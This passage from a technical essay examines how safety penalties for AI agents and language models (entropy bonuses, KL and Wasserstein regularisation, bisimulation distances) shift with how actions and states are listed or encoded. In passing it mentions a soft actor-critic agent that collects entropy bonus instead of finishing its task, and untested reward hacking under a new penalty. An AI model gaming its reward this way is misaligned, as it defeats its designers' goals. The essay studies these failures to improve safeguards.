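One response is to merge states or state-action pairs that differ by less than some tolerance. *Investigating Intra-Abstraction Policies For Non-exact Abstraction Algorithms* (2025) describes algorithms that do this and notes that they may group states or pairs with different values. Finding the smallest model within a given tolerance is also NP-hard, as Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) prove in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes*, although exact equivalence can be decided quickly.

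A tolerance also doesn't determine a single grouping. Suppose 101 states lie in a row, each exactly one tolerance from its neighbours. An algorithm that builds groups around chosen states could form 34 groups if it starts from every third state, or 51 if it starts at one end and works along the row. A metric that counts groups as states would then depend on where the algorithm started.

### Distances between states

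Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a distance. The bisimulation distance between states s and t is the smallest solution of

d(s,t) = max [ c |r(s,a) − r(t,a)| + γ K(s,t,a) ],

where the maximum runs over actions a and rewards lie between 0 and 1. K is the cheapest way of rearranging the next-state probabilities after taking a in s into those after taking a in t, if moving probability from one state to another costs the distance between them. They suggest using the discount factor γ as the weight on K, as here, and setting c to 1 − γ. The distance is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar, and c times the difference between the states' optimal values is never more than the distance.

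Suppose the vase room also has a state with a cracked vase, which earns 0.99 per step instead of 1 and is otherwise like I. With γ = 0.9, its distance d from I satisfies d = 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9d, so d is 0.01. The distance between I and B is 1. Bisimulation would only classify both pairs as different.

Taylor, Precup and Panangaden extend the distance to actions in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*. To compare states s and t, they match each action in s with the closest action in t, and the reverse, rather than matching actions by name. They then take the largest distance among these matches. Listing an action twice doesn't change the result, and adding a near-duplicate changes it only slightly. They also prove that two states are at distance zero exactly when some homomorphism merges them. In a test on a cross-shaped world of 25 cells with a reward in the centre,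 ordinary bisimulation merged none of the cells, but their method quickly reduced them to six or seven groups, close to the natural grouping by distance from the centre.

The guarantees weaken as the discount factor γ approaches 1, which gives future rewards more weight. If Ferns and colleagues' method groups states within 0.01 of a chosen state, their simplest bound allows a state's value to differ from its group's by up to 2 when γ is 0.9 and values range from 0 to 10. When γ is 0.99, the bound is 200, even though no value can exceed 100. This bound also applies only to values under the reward used to build the distance, not to counts of states.

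Without discounting, even the distance can jump. In *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) study systems that run without choices. They define the distance between two states as the smallest probability, over all ways of pairing their runs, that the paired runs ever visibly differ. In one example, a state is at distance 0.05 from each of two others. An arbitrarily small change in the transition probabilities raises one of these distances only slightly but the other to 1.

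Small chances add up in the same way in the vase room. Suppose one robot never knocks the vase over and another knocks it over with probability 0.001 per step. The discounted distance between their situations is 0.009 with γ = 0.9, 0.09 with γ = 0.99 and 0.5 with γ = 0.999. With no discounting it is 1, because the second robot eventually breaks the vase.

Fatmi and colleagues also prove that the distance between two bisimilar states stays small under small errors exactly when the two runs can be paired so that they end up in the same state with probability 1. In the free split, two patterns meet this condition if the robot keeps choosing new arrangements at random, since both runs can move to the same arrangement at the next step. In the chance and chosen splits, each pattern is permanent, so the runs never reach the same state. If each step had a one-in-a-million chance that someone would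 replace a vase broken in the first pattern but not in the second, the undiscounted distance between the two patterns would go from 0 to 1. The paper gives a fast algorithm that checks continuity for any pair of states, so a modeller working with estimated probabilities can find which mergers are fragile.

### Learned distances

In large environments, engineers train a network to place states close together when their bisimulation distance is small. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that one well-known method copes better with visual distractions, but that its representations can collapse or grow without limit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trace two other faults to an imprecise definition of the reward difference and to the fixed weights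 on rewards and next states. Their revised distance compares state-action pairs and uses weights that change during training, and it was effective on two standard sets of robot-control tasks. These methods are designed to help agents learn their tasks and take the written reward as given, so if that reward leaves out the vase, the network learns to leave it out too.

In *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024) define a distance between states without using a reward. They first train a network to keep only the features of a state that help to infer which action the agent took. They then compute the distance from these features and the expected distance between next states, so that an obstacle several steps away also affects it. In a maze task, they replaced the plain background with video clips. This made learning much harder for most of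 the methods they compared, but hardly affected theirs, because the agent's actions didn't influence the video.

For a safety metric, this method would keep the vase, since breaking it shows what the robot did. It would drop the pattern of the shards in the chance split, where it shows nothing more about the action. But it would keep the pattern in the chosen and free splits. It would also ignore a poisonous gas that the agent could neither affect nor be affected by. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that their representation can miss features important to a task.

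Their distance also averages over actions picked uniformly from the list, whereas Ferns and colleagues take a maximum. Duplicate actions therefore change it.

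## Repair by stating a reference measure or a distance

A designer can also keep the encoding and state a formula's implicit assumptions. Entropy gives every entry on a list the same weight, so the designer can replace the equal weights with a stated reference measure. KL divergence treats any two different entries as equally different, so the designer can add a distance that specifies how different each pair is. An engineer who re-encodes the model can then convert the measure or distance along with the rest of the model.

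### Flat minima in neural networks

Neural network researchers found the same problem when measuring flatness. Many of them link good performance on new data to flat minima, where small changes to a network's weights barely raise its loss. A popular measure of flatness is the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. With a single weight, this is the second derivative, and a lower number means a flatter minimum.

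Suppose the loss has one minimum at θ = 1 with second derivative 4, and another at θ = 10 with second derivative 1, so the minimum at 10 is flatter. If an engineer stores the weight as ψ = ln θ, the second derivative at each minimum is multiplied by θ². The values become 4 and 100, so the minimum at 1 is now flatter, although the network computes the same function.

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, trace this to a missing metric G, which gives the length of a small step in the weights. People usually take G to be 1 and drop it from the formula. If the engineer keeps it, G is also multiplied by θ² and becomes 1 and 100 at the two minima. Dividing the second derivative by G then gives 4 and 1 in both coordinates. With many weights, the invariant quantity is the determinant of G⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian.

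This works for any metric. If the engineer had started with ψ and set G to 1 there, the invariant values would have been 4 and 100 in both coordinates, and the minimum at 1 would have been flatter. Kristiadi and colleagues conclude that invariance shouldn't be the basis for choosing a metric, since every metric provides it when transformed properly. That conclusion also applies to safety metrics.

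### Relative entropy

The repair for an entropy bonus is to replace entropy with relative entropy,

−KL(π‖m) = −Σ π(a) ln( π(a)/m(a) ),

where m is a stated measure over actions, scaled to add up to 1. For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. An entropy bonus is already a KL penalty towards the uniform policy, so the repair consists of choosing that reference deliberately and carrying it along when the encoding changes.

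Suppose m gives each of four directions a weight of 1/4. If Right is split into 35 copies, each copy gets 1/140, and the policy with the highest relative entropy still goes right a quarter of the time. For a car's steering, m can be uniform over the quarter turn. A relative entropy target of −1.5 nats then requires as much randomness as a uniform choice over 22% of the range, whether the angle is measured in degrees or radians. With an ordinary entropy target, that share depends on the unit.

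Relative entropy is never positive, so it can't reward an agent for delaying. In the five-position chain where soft actor-critic collected entropy instead of finishing, every step before the end would carry a penalty of at least 0.05, regardless of the action's units.

Stating a reference measure also determines which action is "most probable" when actions are continuous. Engineers often run a trained policy by always choosing the action where its density peaks, but that action depends on the coordinates. Suppose the logarithm of a robot's speed in metres per second follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density of the logarithm peaks at 0, which corresponds to 1 metre per second, but the density of the speed itself peaks at 0.37 metres per second. Kristiadi and colleagues show that dividing the density by a measure that transforms with the coordinates keeps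 the peak at the same place.

Stating a reference measure repairs metrics that sum over entries, but not every metric does. Relative reachability still gave different penalties for the chosen split, even with total weights fixed, because each pattern of shards still counted as a separate target.

### What singles out KL and Fisher information

KL and χ² both belong to the family of f-divergences, which have the form

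Σ q(x) f( p(x)/q(x) ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Like those two, every f-divergence stays the same if a modeller splits an entry and both policies divide it in the same shares.

Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) show in *Information Measures* that a designer who wants a divergence with two properties must use an f-divergence when there are at least three possible outcomes. The first property is that the divergence is a sum of terms, each depending only on the two probabilities of one outcome. The second is that no processing of the outcomes, even random processing, can increase it. With two outcomes, many other divergences also have both properties, such as the squared difference 4(p − q)².

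The exception matters for safety metrics because checking a formula on only two actions can hide a flaw in it. Suppose a policy always goes round the vase, and a reference policy goes round it half the time and breaks it otherwise. The sum of squared differences between their action probabilities is 0.5. If the modeller instead lists ten ways to break the vase, each with a reference probability of 5%, the sum falls to 0.275, even though both policies break the vase as often as before.

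Another family, the Bregman divergences, measures the gap between a convex function and its tangent. The sum of squared differences is one example. Jiao and colleagues also show that, with three or more outcomes, KL is the only Bregman divergence, up to a constant factor, that keeps its value when someone discards details that don't help tell the two distributions apart.

Fisher information plays a similar role for small changes. If a setting θ gives outcome x the probability p(x|θ), it is

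I(θ) = Σ p(x|θ) ( ∂ ln p(x|θ)/∂θ )².

A small change δ in the setting produces a KL divergence of about ½ I(θ) δ² between the old and new outcome distributions. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) checked this approximation by slightly changing the internal activations of 11 language models. The median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, and all 99 ratios lay between 0.948 and 1.224.

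Chentsov's theorem establishes that Fisher information gives essentially the only natural metric on probability distributions. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (Dowty, 2017) explains the conditions and gives a version for exponential families, which include the normal distributions. The original version covers models with finitely many outcomes. It requires a metric defined on all such models that doesn't change when someone replaces the data with a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the model's parameters. Only constant multiples of Fisher information meet this requirement. Later versions cover continuous outcomes under other conditions.

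The theorem doesn't contradict Kristiadi and colleagues, because they change the coordinates of the settings, while Chentsov's condition concerns summaries of the outcomes. Any metric gives the same distances after a change of coordinates if it is converted to the new ones. In the vase room, Fisher information depends on details of the outcome that the action controls, but not on details that chance adds.

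### Reference policies derived from outcomes

These results suggest a way to derive a reference policy from what actions do, without relying on how someone lists them. Let I(a) be the Fisher information that the next state carries about a continuous action a. The Jeffreys density is

ρ(a) = √I(a) / Z,

where Z makes the total probability 1. If an action has several components, I(a) is a matrix and its determinant goes under the root. Under a smooth change of coordinates y = g(a), the information is divided by g′(a)², so its square root is divided by |g′(a)|. A probability density transforms in exactly this way, so engineers working in different coordinates get the same reference policy.

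A shower lever turns through 90 degrees and takes the water from 10 to 50 °C. The first and last 30 degrees of the turn each change the temperature by 4 °C, and the middle 30 degrees change it by 32 °C. If the outcome is a thermometer reading with the same error at every temperature, the Jeffreys density is uniform over temperature and puts 80% of its probability on the middle third of the lever's turn.

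The reference also puts an eighth of its probability on water above 45 °C. If the lever had a dead zone at the cold end, the reference density there would be zero, so a policy that left the lever there would have an infinite KL divergence from the reference. The reference gives more probability to actions where a small adjustment changes the effect a lot, and these are not necessarily safe.

The Jeffreys density causes another problem when actions have many components, because it multiplies the effects of all of them together, including those too small to observe. *Far from Asymptopia* (Abbott and Machta, 2022) studies this density as a starting assumption for estimating the parameters of scientific models. In a model with 26 parameters, most of which had effects too small to observe, it shifted the estimate some 20 standard deviations away from the data. Suppose a robot has 25 joints whose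 effects are undetectable, and each effect is twice as large in one posture as in another. The Jeffreys density is then 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times higher for the first posture.

Abbott and Machta recommend the distribution that maximises the mutual information between the parameters and the data. With actions in place of parameters, this is the capacity-achieving distribution, which attains the maximum that defines empowerment. It is largely unaffected by components whose effects are undetectable. It also works for a finite list of actions, where derivatives with respect to the action are not defined.

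But this reference policy can be extreme. According to *A scaling law from discrete to continuous solutions of channel capacity problems* (2017), it approaches the Jeffreys density when data are plentiful, but when data are scarce it puts all its weight on a few points, often at the edges of the range. If the shower's thermometer had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20 °C, the reference policy would choose fully cold half the time and fully hot the other half. A worse thermometer would therefore make the reference policy more extreme, even though the water would be just as hot.

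When actions are duplicated, more than one distribution over actions can achieve capacity. *Minoration via Mixed Volumes and Cover's Problem for General Channels* (2020) notes that the resulting distribution of outcomes is always unique but that several distributions over inputs may produce it. With 35 copies of Right, the agent must go right a quarter of the time to achieve capacity, but it can divide that quarter among the copies in any way. One such distribution uses a single copy, and any policy that uses another copy has an infinite KL divergence from it. The designer can avoid this by dividing the probability equally among the copies or by comparing distributions of outcomes.

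*Intrinsic Capacity* (2017) proves more broadly that an input can be left out without reducing capacity if its effects are a random mixture of other inputs' effects. For example, a robot with the actions "left", "right" and "toss a coin to decide" loses no capacity if it never tosses the coin. The reference measure could therefore give the coin toss zero probability, even if tossing the coin were the fair way to choose between two people.

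Nobody has shown that staying close to either of these distributions is safe. Both describe how much actions affect outcomes, not which outcomes people want. In the original vase model, the capacity-achieving first move breaks the vase half the time, and in the chosen split with ten patterns it does so 10 times in 11. Where recordings of careful people exist, a reference based on what they do seems a better choice, because it contains some information about what people avoid.

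### Distances between actions

Every f-divergence compares the two policies one entry at a time, so it can't take into account that two entries are similar. Wasserstein distance can. It treats one policy's probabilities as piles of sand and finds the cheapest way to rearrange them into the other's:

W(π, ρ) = min Σ P(i,j) c(i,j).

Here c(i,j) is the cost of moving a unit of probability from entry i to entry j. P is a coupling, a table of how much probability moves between each pair of entries, whose row and column sums must match π and ρ. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) stresses that the result depends on the distance chosen between the entries.

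If duplicates are at distance zero from each other and equally far from everything else, moving probability between them adds nothing to the penalty. Suppose going round the vase and going through it are at distance 1, and the ten ways of going through are at distance 0 from each other. With a 50/50 reference, always going round has a penalty of 0.5. Always breaking the vase has the same penalty, whether the robot uses one way or all ten. The KL penalty was much larger for using only one way than for using all ten.

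Near-duplicates also cause no jump here, although they did with merging. For the 35 buttons whose effects differ by a millimetre from one to the next, c is at most 0.034 metres when any button is replaced with any other.

However, using a distance doesn't repair a bad reference. If someone rebuilds the reference as uniform over the 11 entries, the penalty is 1/11 for always breaking the vase and 10/11 for always going round it.

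### A Wasserstein penalty for language models

*Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to training from human feedback. In its example, models label a picture of a small cat. The reference model nearly always outputs "cat", while one trained model most often outputs "kitten" and another "table". KL divergence is infinite for both trained models, and Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL, is the same for both. The Wasserstein distance to the reference is smaller for the "kitten" model than for the "table" model.

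The method measures the distance between two tokens as the straight-line distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the reference model represents them. At each position in a reply, an algorithm repeatedly rescales the rows and columns of a table until its totals match the two models' next-token probabilities. This gives a penalty for each token, which the trainer subtracts from the reward as it would a KL penalty. To save computation, the method treats all but each token's 512 nearest neighbours as infinitely far away. It also keeps only the 128 most probable tokens from each model, plus the sampled one, and groups the rest together. A training step takes 2.5% longer than with KL.

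GPT-4 compared the replies of models trained with each penalty. The starting model in the table had learned only from example replies.

| Model and task | KL beats starting model | Wasserstein beats starting model | Wasserstein beats KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, summaries | 84.8% | 92.4% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-2B, dialogue | 82.8% | 85.2% | 61.6% |
| Gemma-7B, summaries | 91.2% | 92.4% | 53.2% |
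| Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, dialogue | 71.6% | 75.2% | 56.0% |

On programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 8.79% at the first attempt with the Wasserstein penalty and 8.32% with KL.

The gains are fairly consistent, but it is unclear how much of them comes from measuring similarity accurately. On the summaries, rescaling the table 30 times instead of ten should give a more accurate distance, yet the win rate over KL fell from 60.8% to 53.6%. Measuring the angle between embeddings instead of the distance between them gave a win rate of 64.4%. The experiments measured the quality of summaries, code and conversation, but did not test whether the penalty prevents reward hacking.

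Unlike KL summed over tokens, the penalty depends on how the tokenizer splits the text, because Wasserstein distance has no chain rule. If any two different tokens are at distance 1, the distance for the three answers about the mushroom is 0.35 when each word is one token. When "unsafe" and "unclear" are split after "un", the first token contributes 0.30 and the second 0.20, for a total of 0.50.

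### Smoothing and duplicates

The algorithm that Na and colleagues use is fast because it minimises a smoothed version of the distance,

Σ P(i,j) c(i,j) − H(P)/λ,

where H(P) is the entropy of the coupling and λ, which they set to 100, controls the smoothing. H(P) is a sum over pairs of listed tokens, so duplicates matter again.

An identity in *An Optimal Transport approach for the Schrödinger bridge problem* (2019) shows how. Applied to a finite list, it gives

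−H(P) = KL(P‖π⊗ρ) − H(π) − H(ρ),

where π⊗ρ is the coupling that pairs tokens from the two models independently. The reference's entropy H(ρ) is fixed, but H(π) is the entropy of the model in training. Subtracting β times the smoothed distance from the reward therefore adds an ordinary entropy bonus with temperature β/λ. A model that lists a token k times and uses the copies equally lowers the token's penalty by ln k/λ.

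With 35 copies and λ = 100, the reduction is 0.036. In one of Na and colleagues' comparisons, the average distance between the ten most likely next tokens was between 3.6 and 3.8, so the effect would be about 1% of a typical distance. With shorter distances or more smoothing, the effect can be large. The table gives the penalties in the vase room for λ = 10, with a 50/50 reference divided equally among ten ways of breaking the vase, and omits a constant that is the same for every policy.

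| Penalty | Always go round | Always break, one way | Always break, all ten ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Smoothed with H(P) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Smoothed relative to π⊗ρ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last row replaces −H(P) with KL(P‖π⊗ρ), as *Debiaser Beware* (2022) does in its definition of smoothed transport. With this change, the result no longer depends on duplicates. Any coupling on the short list can be extended to the long list by dividing each entry among the copies in proportion to the probabilities the two policies give them, which changes neither the cost nor the KL term. No coupling on the long list can achieve a lower total, because merging the copies leaves the cost the same and never raises the KL term.

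When optimal transport compares two fixed distributions, as it often does, the two kinds of smoothing differ only by a constant. The choice matters here because training changes one of the distributions. *Forward Tangent-Centered Sinkhorn DRO* (2026) makes a related point about a fixed table of weights on the pairs. Multiplying each row and column of the table by a factor adds a term to the smoothed cost that depends on the distribution that varies.

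The relative version also removes the entropy bonus, so the trained model's replies may become less varied. A designer who wants variety can add a relative entropy bonus with a stated measure. Both shortcuts also need attention because they count listed tokens. If a token had more than 512 copies, all of its nearest neighbours would be copies.

### What the distance has to get right

Wasserstein distance comes with a guarantee about harm. Suppose h(i) is the harm done by entry i, and the harm of any two entries differs by at most L times the distance between them. The difference in expected harm between the trained policy and the reference is then

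Σ P(i,j) ( h(i) − h(j) ) ≤ L Σ P(i,j) c(i,j),

and for the cheapest coupling the right side is L times the Wasserstein distance. So if two entries are close together, they have to be about equally harmful. Otherwise L is very large and the bound is of little use.

Token embeddings may not meet this condition, because words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings even when they are not interchangeable. Suppose the embeddings for "5" and "50" are 0.2 apart, while unrelated words are 1 apart. The reference recommends 5 milligrams of a medicine 99% of the time and 50 milligrams 1% of the time. A model that always recommends 50 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference, but a Wasserstein distance of about 0.2. The Wasserstein distance would be about five times as large if the model instead replaced "5" with a harmless but unrelated word.

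Distances between embeddings also depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Picozzi points out that a network can compute the same outputs after any invertible linear change in the coordinates of its internal activations, if its later weights compensate. The same applies to embeddings. Suppose "kitten" differs from "cat" by 1 in one coordinate and "table" differs from "cat" by 3 in another. If an engineer stretches the first coordinate by a factor of ten and adjusts the next layer to match, the model's output stays the same, but "kitten" is now 10 away from "cat" while "table" is still 3 away. The engineer can preserve the original distances by adjusting the distance formula to match the new coordinates, but had no particular reason to prefer the original coordinates.

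Distances based on a model's outputs are less arbitrary. Picozzi compared ten language models by how far apart each one placed the same pieces of text. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 when the distances came from the Fisher metric on next-token probabilities, against 0.62 when they came from activations in the middle layers. Designers using different models would therefore get more similar penalties if they based them on outputs. But all the models could give the same distances and still place two doses very close together.

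Costs can also come from bisimulation distances, but these reflect only the reward that the modeller used to build them. The Wasserstein formula works with any costs, so a designer can also correct particular pairs by hand, for example by setting "5" and "50" far apart in medical replies. These corrections protect patients only from the confusions that someone thought to look for.
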